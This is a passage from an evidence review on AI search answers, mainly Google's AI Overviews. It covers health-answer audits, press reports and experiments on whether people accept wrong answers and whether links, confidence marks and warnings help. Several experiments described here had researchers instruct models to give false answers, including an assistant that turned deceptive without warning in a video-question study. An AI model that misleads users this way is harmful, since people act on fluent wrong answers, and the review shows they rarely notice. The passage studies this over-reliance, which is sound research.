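The researchers also found, in the code of the results page, 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. Google therefore seems to check answers after the model writes them and hide some bad ones.

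Asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" had no clear effect on whether the overview stressed benefits or harms. This is reassuring, because the advice should not depend on how the question is worded.

### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some overviews were giving false or misleading health information, using examples that its reporters had chosen.

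The clearest case was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The overview gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up. The overview also did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

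Google removed the overview for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". But the Guardian still got overviews when it searched for the same information by typing "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range". Google said it was reviewing these examples. It did not remove overviews on cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Google defended them, saying they linked to reputable sources and included advice on when to seek expert help.

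The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* quotes Google's further defence that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it.

This may be true, but it does not answer the objection about the liver tests. Even if an overview correctly copies a normal range from a hospital's website, that range can be wrong for a particular reader's test. Checking the overview against its sources would not reveal the missing warning either. The charity that objected was worried about this kind of false reassurance.

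The placement of Google's disclaimers also weakens its point about expert advice. Google did not deny that the disclaimers are missing when users first see medical advice, or that they appear below the overview in smaller, lighter type, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. A patient who reads only the numbers won't see the warning.

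The British Liver Trust says it identified the problem with liver tests in early 2025, many months before Google withdrew the two overviews. In November 2026 the charity, by then renamed Liver UK, joined other health charities in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information (Liver UK, 2026). They also want someone to monitor how this information affects patient safety, which would address Menczer's complaint that nobody outside the companies can see the harm.

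### Are the ordinary results any better?

Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the ordinary results against the physicians' rubrics. A single page from a hospital website might also have missed most of the points, so the 38.2% doesn't show that people would learn more from links.

Some comparisons favour AI. Hu and colleagues rated 96.6% of overviews as highly relevant to the question, compared with 88.7% of featured snippets, and overviews more often advised seeing a professional. When only the most frequently cited sites were counted, social media, shops and other low-credibility sources supplied 17% of the overviews' citations but 35% of the ordinary links. The Northwestern audit found the ordinary results slightly more trustworthy, probably because it counted only the top five, whereas Hu and colleagues included links further down the page, many of them to Reddit.

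In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, two physicians rated answers about drugs for lupus, an autoimmune disease. ChatGPT-4o averaged 5.83 out of 6 for accuracy, compared with 4.75 for Google Web Search, and its answers were also more complete. The difference is large, but the study covered one narrow subject and tested a chatbot rather than AI search answers.

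People also need to use a better answer well to benefit from it. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, people using Microsoft Copilot did better than people using Google on two of eight tasks about the Australian health system, with no clear difference on the other six.

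## Experiments on whether people accept wrong answers

To find out how many people accept wrong answers from a search engine, researchers give participants a task, arrange for a search tool to get part of it wrong, and record what the participants decide.

Researchers call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, distinguish it from trust. Trust is an attitude that people can report in a survey, while reliance is a behavior, so someone who says they distrust AI may still copy its answer.

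### Two rates, not one

Researchers can measure over-reliance by how often people adopt the system's answer when it is wrong. They also need to know how often people adopt the answer when it is right, because a person who rejects every answer would get a perfect score on the first measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term under-reliance for rejecting correct advice.

Agreement with the system isn't enough to show reliance, since a person who agrees with a wrong answer may have believed it beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes one solution, which is to ask for an answer both before and after the advice. Researchers then count how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the system was wrong, and how often people who were wrong at first switched when the system was right.

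People who use a search engine often have no initial answer for researchers to record before they search, so search experiments usually compare them with a control group that gets only ordinary links. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that other studies only check whether people are more accurate with the AI than without it. That comparison doesn't measure how often people accept the AI's wrong answers.

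Suppose a person alone gets 70% of questions right, a system gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows how many of 1,000 questions the person gets right under four policies.

| What the person does | When the system is right (900) | When the system is wrong (100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Accepts every answer | 900 | 0 | 900 |
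| Accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 846 | 42 | 888 |
| Accepts only the right answers | 900 | 70 | 970 |

A person who accepts every answer the system gives gets 200 more questions right overall, but also gets wrong every question the system does, including 70 they would have got right alone.

The sceptic in the third row rejects 60% of the system's wrong answers but still ends up with slightly fewer correct answers than someone who accepts everything. Rejecting a right answer loses 0.3 of a correct answer on average and rejecting a wrong one gains 0.7, but the system gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. To do better than blind acceptance, the sceptic would have to reject wrong answers at nearly four times the rate of right ones ((900 × 0.3) ÷ (100 × 0.7) ≈ 3.9), but the actual ratio is only three (60% against 20%).

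Accepting every answer is therefore reasonable for questions about film release dates but not for questions about drug doses, where the harm from one mistake can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of correct answers.

### Choosing between two cars

An early experiment on search nearly matched the second row of that table. In the spring of 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to pretend that they ran a delivery service and were buying vehicles (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023). In each of five tasks, participants had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. About half, chosen at random, used an ordinary search engine built on Bing. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose and gave no links. The Microsoft Research team published the work in 2025 as *Effects of LLM-based Search on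 Decision Making*.

The GPT tool cut the average time per task from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four tasks, where the tool was usually reliable, its users chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 92% for users of ordinary search, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers picked the fifth task because the tool tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the instructions asked for the space with them folded down. Accuracy was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the GPT tool.

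All 51 people with the GPT tool adopted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and none of them seems to have noticed the mistake. The 47% who chose correctly were the other 24, who had received a right answer, in some cases because they had put the question in their own words instead of pasting in the instructions.

The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large SUV, but nobody who saw it asked about that measurement again. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable, and users of the GPT tool were much happier with the experience, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 in the other group.

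In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the numbers in the answers. A model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates, and the tool marked a number in red if that probability was 50% or less. One group also saw more probable numbers in green. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every search except the first search in the last task, so that it would probably make a mistake there with low confidence.

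On that task, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to search again. Among people with colours who first asked for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 made a useful follow-up search when the numbers were reliable, and 15 of 31 did when they were unreliable. Still, about half of those given unreliable numbers saw a warning in red and didn't check.

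The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning, but it does not show that a search engine can provide one. The researchers had arranged for the mistake to coincide with low confidence, and a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. They had to use the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not expose the probabilities for GPT-3.5.

### A false overview above real links

The car shoppers had no links, so they could check the GPT tool's answers only by asking it again. An AI Overview, by contrast, appears above ordinary search results that may contradict it. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those results keep people from accepting wrong answers.

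They recruited 261 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave each of them one of three health questions:

- Do antioxidants help with female subfertility?
- Does melatonin help treat and prevent jet lag?
- Does traction help low back pain?

According to reviews by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, only melatonin helps. One group had a page with ten links. A second had the same kind of page with an AI overview on top, written by a model that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone sought a direct answer to the question. A third group had the false overview and a chatbot, the copilot, which coached people in judging sources but declined to answer the question.

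| What people saw | People | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten links | 88 | 65.9% | 5.33 |
| Links and a false overview | 81 | 43.2% | 5.27 |
| Links, a false overview and the copilot | 92 | 52.2% | 5.08 |

The false overview lowered the share of people who answered correctly by 23 percentage points compared with links alone, or about a third of those who would otherwise have been right. The odds of a correct answer fell further, because odds compare right answers with wrong ones. They were about 1.9 to 1 with links and 0.76 to 1 with the overview, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.39. After adjustment for the question and for how familiar people were with it, the odds ratio was 0.26.

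Confidence hardly changed, so people who had been misled would have had no feeling of doubt to prompt a second look.

The links misled people too, since a third of participants who had only links answered incorrectly. Result snippets with only a "yes" answer were twice as common as those with only a "no", and people strongly preferred to click on the "yes" ones. This may be why 89% of participants were right about melatonin, where the correct answer is yes, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction.

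It also suggests that people accept some false overviews more readily than others. If the three groups were spread evenly over the questions and everyone with links alone was right about melatonin, then about five in six of those with a false overview must also have been right about it. The false overviews probably misled people mostly on the other two questions, where the false answer was yes and many of the snippets below the overview supported it.

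The copilot group scored 14 points lower than the group with links alone, with an odds ratio of 0.49 and a p-value of 0.043. That p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0125 that Bink and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses. They conclude that the copilot group performed as well as the group with links alone, but the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that. The copilot group scored 9 points higher than the group with only the overview, but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the copilot helped.

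Many people disliked being coached. One complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you", and the paper takes its title from another participant's plea for an answer. Participants talked to the copilot for about three minutes on average, and fewer than half then opened a search result.

### An assistant that began to deceive

Bink and colleagues had no group that saw a correct overview, so they could measure the harm from a false overview but not the benefit of a correct one. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues measured both in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026). In their experiment, 917 people from Britain and the United States each answered nine questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some had only the videos, while the others also had an assistant, based on Gemini 3 Flash, that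 could process the videos and answer questions about them.

The assistant was helpful throughout for one group. For another, it was helpful for two rounds of three questions, then gave plausible false answers in the third round without warning. The researchers also recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The reported figures for videos of one to five minutes are as follows.

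| Accuracy on longer videos | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 17% |

The fall to about 20%, which also occurred with videos of under a minute, therefore applies only to answers that people gave without watching the relevant part. In the deceptive round, these were 60% of answers for longer videos and 45% for shorter ones. Across all answers, accuracy on longer videos with the deceptive assistant was about 43%, which is still very poor for questions whose answers were one click away.

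Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, but some people became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With longer videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%.

Among people who didn't watch, the helpful assistant added about 35 points on longer videos and the deceptive one took away about 32. On these figures, such people would do better without an assistant only if it were wrong more than about half the time. This is a rough estimate because people chose whether to watch. Those who skipped the video when they had no assistant may have been less careful, or more sure of what they already knew, than those who skipped it because they had one. The assistant also changed how many people watched, with more of them going straight to it as the rounds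 went on.

Møller and colleagues caution that their result reflects trust the assistant had earned in the first two rounds. Another experiment suggests that the assistant may not have needed to earn that trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the chatbot persuaded people in the last conversation.

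When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart. People also tended to rely heavily on the chatbots from the start, and to rely on them less only after seeing evidence of mistakes.

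The questions were hard. People in an earlier trial got 47% of them right, about what they would get by guessing between two options, so they had little knowledge to help them notice wrong answers. The chatbot also argued for its answers, which AI search usually doesn't do. But search is like the condition without feedback in that someone who reads that traction helps back pain, and tries it, may never find out that the answer was wrong.

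### One-sided summaries and opinions

Even when a search is about a disputed subject with no agreed answer, an overview can influence people by what it selects. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults an imitation results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). (This is a different Xu from the one who led the audit of trending queries.) Every page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

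On a scale from 1 to 6, attitudes to the product or practice averaged 3.81 after a summary of benefits, 3.43 with no summary and 3.05 after a summary of harms. Compared with no summary, the effect was 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms. An effect of 0.25 is small. If you picked at random one person who had read about the benefits and one who had seen no summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

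According to the abstract, summaries also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The results support this only for summaries of harms, which had effects of 0.21 and 0.23. The effects for summaries of benefits, 0.09 and 0.04, were too small to distinguish from chance.

The summary's position on the page mattered less. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. For a summary of benefits, the increase was 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Google therefore probably wouldn't reduce an overview's influence much by moving it down the page.

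Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so people who saw no summary had the same information available. Leaving information out of the summaries was enough to change opinions, and a check against the sources would miss this fault.

About a fifth of the participants, 387 people, were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. Some had seen one and said they hadn't, and others reported one that wasn't there. Excluding these participants barely changed the results. Xu, Dash and colleagues point out that the label was in fairly small type, and that people who know little about AI may not think of such text as separate. These mistakes count against the Berlin court's view that a reasonably attentive user recognises an overview for what it is, but not decisively, because participants were paid a dollar to look at a static page and had no reason to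 care who had written it.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare and too varied to study efficiently. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a researcher who wants 100 people to see an error on a given question needs about 2,000 participants, and those 100 may not all see the same error. If the researcher plants the error, 100 people are enough, and random assignment makes it very likely that any difference from the control group is due to the error. These experiments therefore give good evidence that a fluent wrong answer causes people to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid.

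These experiments are weak evidence of how often people accept wrong answers outside the laboratory. Participants earn a small fixed fee and lose nothing by being wrong. They may also take the tool's presence as a hint that they should use it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who planted errors in a chatbot's replies to 77 people, told them to complete the tasks with the chatbot. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some participants in their car-shopping experiment may have thought their job was to repeat what the tool told them. They reply that random assignment would spread such people evenly between the groups. But only people whose tool gave an answer could repeat it, so this misunderstanding could still have exaggerated the effect.

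The tasks are also unusual. Every participant shopping for a car had to compare two models, but in Bing's records for 2022, fewer than one in 200 searches about popular SUVs named two. A real buyer would probably also visit a showroom and see how big the boot is.

A planted error can be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. In the health and video experiments, researchers told their models to be wrong, and a model told to give a plausible false answer may be more convincing than one that has misread a joke about glue. But GPT-3.5 made the mistake about the 4Runner without being told to, and nobody caught it.

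Most of these experiments record only the final decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three steps: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they use it. Nearly all of the 18 studies it reviews measured use, but only two looked at doubt. People who never doubted a wrong answer need a different remedy from people who doubted it but could not find a way to check it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues logged clicks and keystrokes and found a third group, who hesitated, asked the same chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error.

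Experiments can also use the errors a model produces on its own. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. These participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used whatever they normally would. A model's accuracy when tested alone can therefore overstate how much it helps its users.

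The harm depends on how often the answers are wrong as well as how much people over-rely on them. As a rough illustration, suppose AI Overviews had the 9% error rate that Oumi found, and each false overview lowered the chance of a correct answer by 23 percentage points, as in the health experiment. Out of 1,000 searches, 90 would show a wrong overview, and about 20 people would end up with a wrong answer that they would have avoided with links alone. The other 910 overviews would need to prevent a wrong answer for only about 2% of the people who saw them to offset that number, though not necessarily the harm. Both rates come from unusually hard questions, so the true figures could be quite different.

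## Experiments on citations, confidence marks and warnings

A search company can try to protect people from wrong answers by adding links, marking doubtful passages or posting a warning. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies meant to get people to weigh the evidence themselves, such as links, from those that tell people how reliable the system is, such as confidence marks.

Links and warnings can change how much people trust answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Links that raised these figures to 90% and 50%, or a warning that lowered them to 70% and 30%, would shift trust in right and wrong answers by the same amount. A feature that left the first figure at 80% and cut the second to 20% would calibrate trust, or bring it into line with accuracy.

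### The same text under different labels

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several features on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024, just before Google launched AI Overviews. They used the text of answers that Google's trial version had given to nine questions. Five questions were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The others were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change.

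Each person was randomly assigned to one of six groups and rated all nine answers. One group saw plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI text with one added feature.

The trust score is the average of five ratings, each from 1 to 7, of how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased the answer seemed. People also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows differences from the group that saw plain AI text.

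| Change | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Passages marked in colour | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Google's explanation of the system added | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful added | +0.02 | +0.02 |

These effects are small. The regressions in the supplement imply that trust scores had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so links raised trust by roughly 0.07 standard deviations and colours lowered it by 0.13. The one-sided summaries about raw milk and fluoride shifted attitudes by about 0.25.

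The evidence that people trust text less when they think AI wrote it is also weak. The main analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as independent, but each person gave nine, and a trusting person tends to rate all nine highly. As a check, Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the real ones. For the AI label's effect on trust, this happened in 27% of reshuffles. The evidence is stronger for the label's effect on sharing (2.4%) and for the effect of links on trust (3%).

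A trust rating also does not measure over-reliance, because nobody had to act on the answers and the policy debates have no agreed correct answer. Someone who calls a text on gun control trustworthy may simply agree with it. Lower trust is an improvement only if the text deserves less trust, and the experiment was not designed to compare trust in accurate and inaccurate answers.

### Links that nobody opens

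For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral compared answers with valid links to answers in which they had replaced one link. The replacement was broken for five questions and led to an irrelevant page for two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could be due to chance.

A broken link looks like any other until someone clicks it, and people in the group with links made only about one extra click for every three answers, counting clicks anywhere on the page. The experiment therefore mostly shows that people think better of answers with links, even when they have not opened the links.

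It also includes an accidental test of a wrong answer. Google's text on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding links significantly raised trust in this answer, although anyone who opened that article could have seen the mistake.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied the number of citations. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so a company would gain little trust by adding more links after the first.

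Some people saw random citations, which the researchers had taken from answers to other participants' questions. According to the abstract, even these raised trust, but the regression gives weaker support for this. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The gap in ratings between answers with valid and random citations is puzzling too, because hardly anyone could have noticed the difference. The citations were bare numerals, and the web address appeared only when someone held the mouse over one. People did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations. If they could tell the difference only by checking, each check would have had to lower the rating by nearly three points. But answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. Part of the gap probably comes from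 chance differences between the people in each group.

More people checked at least one citation when there were five (59 of 101) than when there was one (24 of 96), though some may have done so by accident as the mouse crossed the row of five numerals. People gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they regard checking as a sign of distrust. But people may check the answers they already doubt, so the lower ratings don't show that checking lowers trust.

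### Why coloured passages helped in one task and not in others

In the car-buying experiment, red marks on improbable numbers roughly doubled the share of people who chose correctly on the task with the planted error. In Li and Aral's experiment, colours made people trust the answers less. Both results can be right, because a person who catches an error should trust that answer less.

Li and Aral's figures suggest that colours lowered trust only when uncertain passages alone were marked, although they write that trust also fell when confident passages were marked as well. Each coloured answer had either orange marks for uncertain passages only, or orange marks and green ones for confident passages. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. Overall, colours lowered trust by 0.16 points. If each version made up about half of the ratings, trust fell by about 0.33 points with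 orange alone and hardly changed with both colours.

Li and Aral added the colours by hand and did not base them on the model's own confidence. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims that other web pages contradicted. Participants were told roughly what the colours meant. It is sensible to trust a claim less after learning that other sources dispute it, so the fall in trust with orange alone may have been an improvement, but the trust scores can't show whether it was.

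Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured people's decisions instead. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

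| Form of the advice on logic questions | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Improbable words marked in colour | 52% | 38% |
| Reminder to verify added | 71% | 44% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

People who saw the colours accepted less wrong advice, by 18 percentage points, but also less right advice, by 14 points. The 14-point drop could be due to chance, but the results give little sign that the colours helped people tell right advice from wrong. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. None of the features clearly improved people's judgement of when to follow the advice on the jars.

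The marks in the car experiment had two advantages. By design, they pointed to the number that was wrong, whereas an improbable word in a chain of reasoning may just be an unusual choice. The car shoppers could also search again. Bo and colleagues asked people not to consult outside sources, so someone who doubted a passage could check it only by thinking harder.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A search engine can also show uncertainty in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people and eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose four right and four wrong answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and showed them with links. Participants could also use any other source.

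One group saw the answers without any added doubt. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, agreement with it fell from 81% to 75% and the share of correct answers rose from 64% to 73%. General expressions of doubt had weaker effects, with 78% agreement and 68% correct, and neither figure differed significantly from the results when the AI expressed no doubt. People who saw no AI answers got 74% right, but this comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because the experiment was designed so that half of its answers were wrong.

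Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the AI had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimates are rough.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers, never with doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: answer without doubt | 92% | 44% |
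| First-person group: answer with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| General group: answer without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| General group: answer with doubt | 83% | 48% |

The researchers added doubtful openings to answers at random, so the openings gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They still helped people reject wrong answers more than they discouraged people from accepting right ones, probably because they prompted some people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with doubtful openings and 23% of the others. Even so, people who saw a wrong answer with a doubtful opening did worse than people who saw no answer.

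Kim and colleagues conclude that the first person works better, but the evidence is mixed. The two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, and within each group, the general wording made the bigger difference between doubtful and other answers. First-person doubt may instead have made people warier of the whole system, since those who saw it also did better on wrong answers that expressed no doubt. It also made them less keen to use the system, with an average rating of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without doubt and 3.4 with general doubt.

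The experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on people's own reports of checking. People clicked a link for about a third of the answers, but for about two-thirds they said they had based their decision on reading the linked sources. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source, and one person wrote about accepting an answer when the title agreed with it.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many phrases and reports reliance of 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the drop after an expression of doubt is far larger than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where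 people still agreed with over 70% of answers that expressed doubt. Those answers went on to give a detailed explanation with links, which may have reassured people.

### The notice that is always there

Doubt expressed in a particular answer at least seems to be about that answer. A standing notice, like the "Info quality may vary" that Google put above its trial answers, is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can help only by making people check more or think harder in general.

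Bo and colleagues report the best result for such a notice, a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know the user's situation. On the logic questions, people who saw it accepted less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and it was the only feature that significantly improved the ratio between the two. However, the p-value was 0.04 in an experiment with many comparisons, and the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates. It should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

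Kıyak and colleagues, in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's actual notice on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other possible diagnosis. Half the students saw the notice prominently displayed. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, it did not meaningfully change what they did. The students already gave the feedback unusually little weight, so a warning had little room to reduce it.

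We learn less from this about people who trust a chatbot too much. The researchers also made each case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the trial could show whether the notice made students more stubborn but not whether it helped them reject bad advice.

Moving the notice may not help much either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain or bold type, or nowhere. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the averages ranged from 3.23 to 3.40 out of 5 when there was one, compared with 3.12 when there was none. The differences were not significant. Because people reported moderate influence even without a disclaimer, their ratings are not a reliable measure of its effect, and the survey can't show whether placement matters. Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can increase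 trust by making an AI seem honest, but bases this on a few written comments.

A longer explanation did no better in Li and Aral's experiment. It was based on Google's own account of the system and covered both its use of high-quality pages and its tendency to misread them. Average trust did not change, but trust rose among people who had never used generative AI, who may be the least able to spot a mistake.

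These experiments give little reason to think that a general notice would have protected the Munich publisher, because a reader told that AI can make mistakes still doesn't know that this particular accusation is false.

### What a successful design would have to show

One study in Blanchard and colleagues' review applies signal detection theory to people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help. The theory separates sensitivity (how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) from response bias (how readily they accept answers, right or wrong). A successful feature would raise sensitivity, while one that only shifts the bias may help in one product and do harm in another.

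If a feature prevents some errors on wrong answers but causes some on right ones, it increases the number of correct decisions only when

error rate × points gained on wrong answers > (1 − error rate) × points lost on right answers

Oumi measured a 9% error rate for AI Overviews. At that rate, a expression of doubt that lowers users' accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right must raise it by about ten points when the AI is wrong to break even. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, answers that opened with doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right, a ratio of less than three. Placed at random in a system that is 91% accurate, such openings would leave people with fewer correct answers. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because when the AI was right, the first-person group as a whole did no worse than the group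 that never saw doubt.

A search engine can do much better if it expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 90 of them wrong, and expresses doubt in 100. If it chooses those 100 at random, about nine will be wrong, and by the same figures people will end up with about two fewer correct answers. If half of the 100 are wrong, people will end up with about three more. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident, so a company would need to show that its search engine expresses doubt in the worse answers, and that people respond to it.

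A convincing trial would also have to test the feature for longer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every time. Li and Aral saw a hint of something similar in sessions that averaged about 14 minutes. People with links spent longer than other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank. The trial would have to follow people for weeks as they searched for things they wanted to know and encountered errors the system made on its own.

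User satisfaction would be a poor basis for choosing between these designs. Links raised trust even when one was broken, while expressions of doubt in the first person made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. A company that relied on user ratings could easily keep the links and remove the expressions of doubt.

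## Records of what users do, and surveys of what they say

People in an experiment search because a researcher asked them to, while browser records show what people do after searches of their own, when they may care a lot about the answer or hardly at all. The main records on AI Overviews show what people clicked, but not whether the overview was right or anyone believed it.

### A month of Google searches

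*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Ipsos, a polling company, had recruited them from a sample of home addresses, and they had agreed to install tracking software. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers collected the results pages for these searches and found an overview on about 18% of them. They then looked at what each person had done after each visit.

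| Next step | With an overview | Without an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

A session counted as ended when the user left the browser for at least five seconds. After most of the other visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that the results page didn't list.

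The 1% figure for clicks on cited sources is probably too low. The researchers collected each overview ten days to six weeks after the search, and counted a click only if the next page the user visited matched one of the overview's first three links. Xu and colleagues found that overviews for the same query on different days almost never cited exactly the same pages, so some people may have clicked a source in March that the overview no longer cited in April.

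The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that overviews reduce clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others. Someone who types the name of a bank wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may only want the number. Suppose people click a result after 6% of quick factual searches and 16% of all others, whether or not there is an overview. If quick factual searches make up 80% of searches with an overview and 10% of those without, the click rates will be 8% and 15%, even though the overviews have no effect.

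Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that controlled for the person, the length of the query, whether it began with a question word and whether it had both a noun and a verb. People were still less likely to click, and more likely to end the session, when there was an overview. The difference in ending the session depended heavily on the kind of search. Among queries without both a noun and a verb, the odds of ending the session were 61% higher with an overview if the query was not a question, but only 18% higher if it was. Other differences, such as how much detail the person wanted, could explain some of what remains, and the researchers make no causal claim.

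### Hiding the overviews at random

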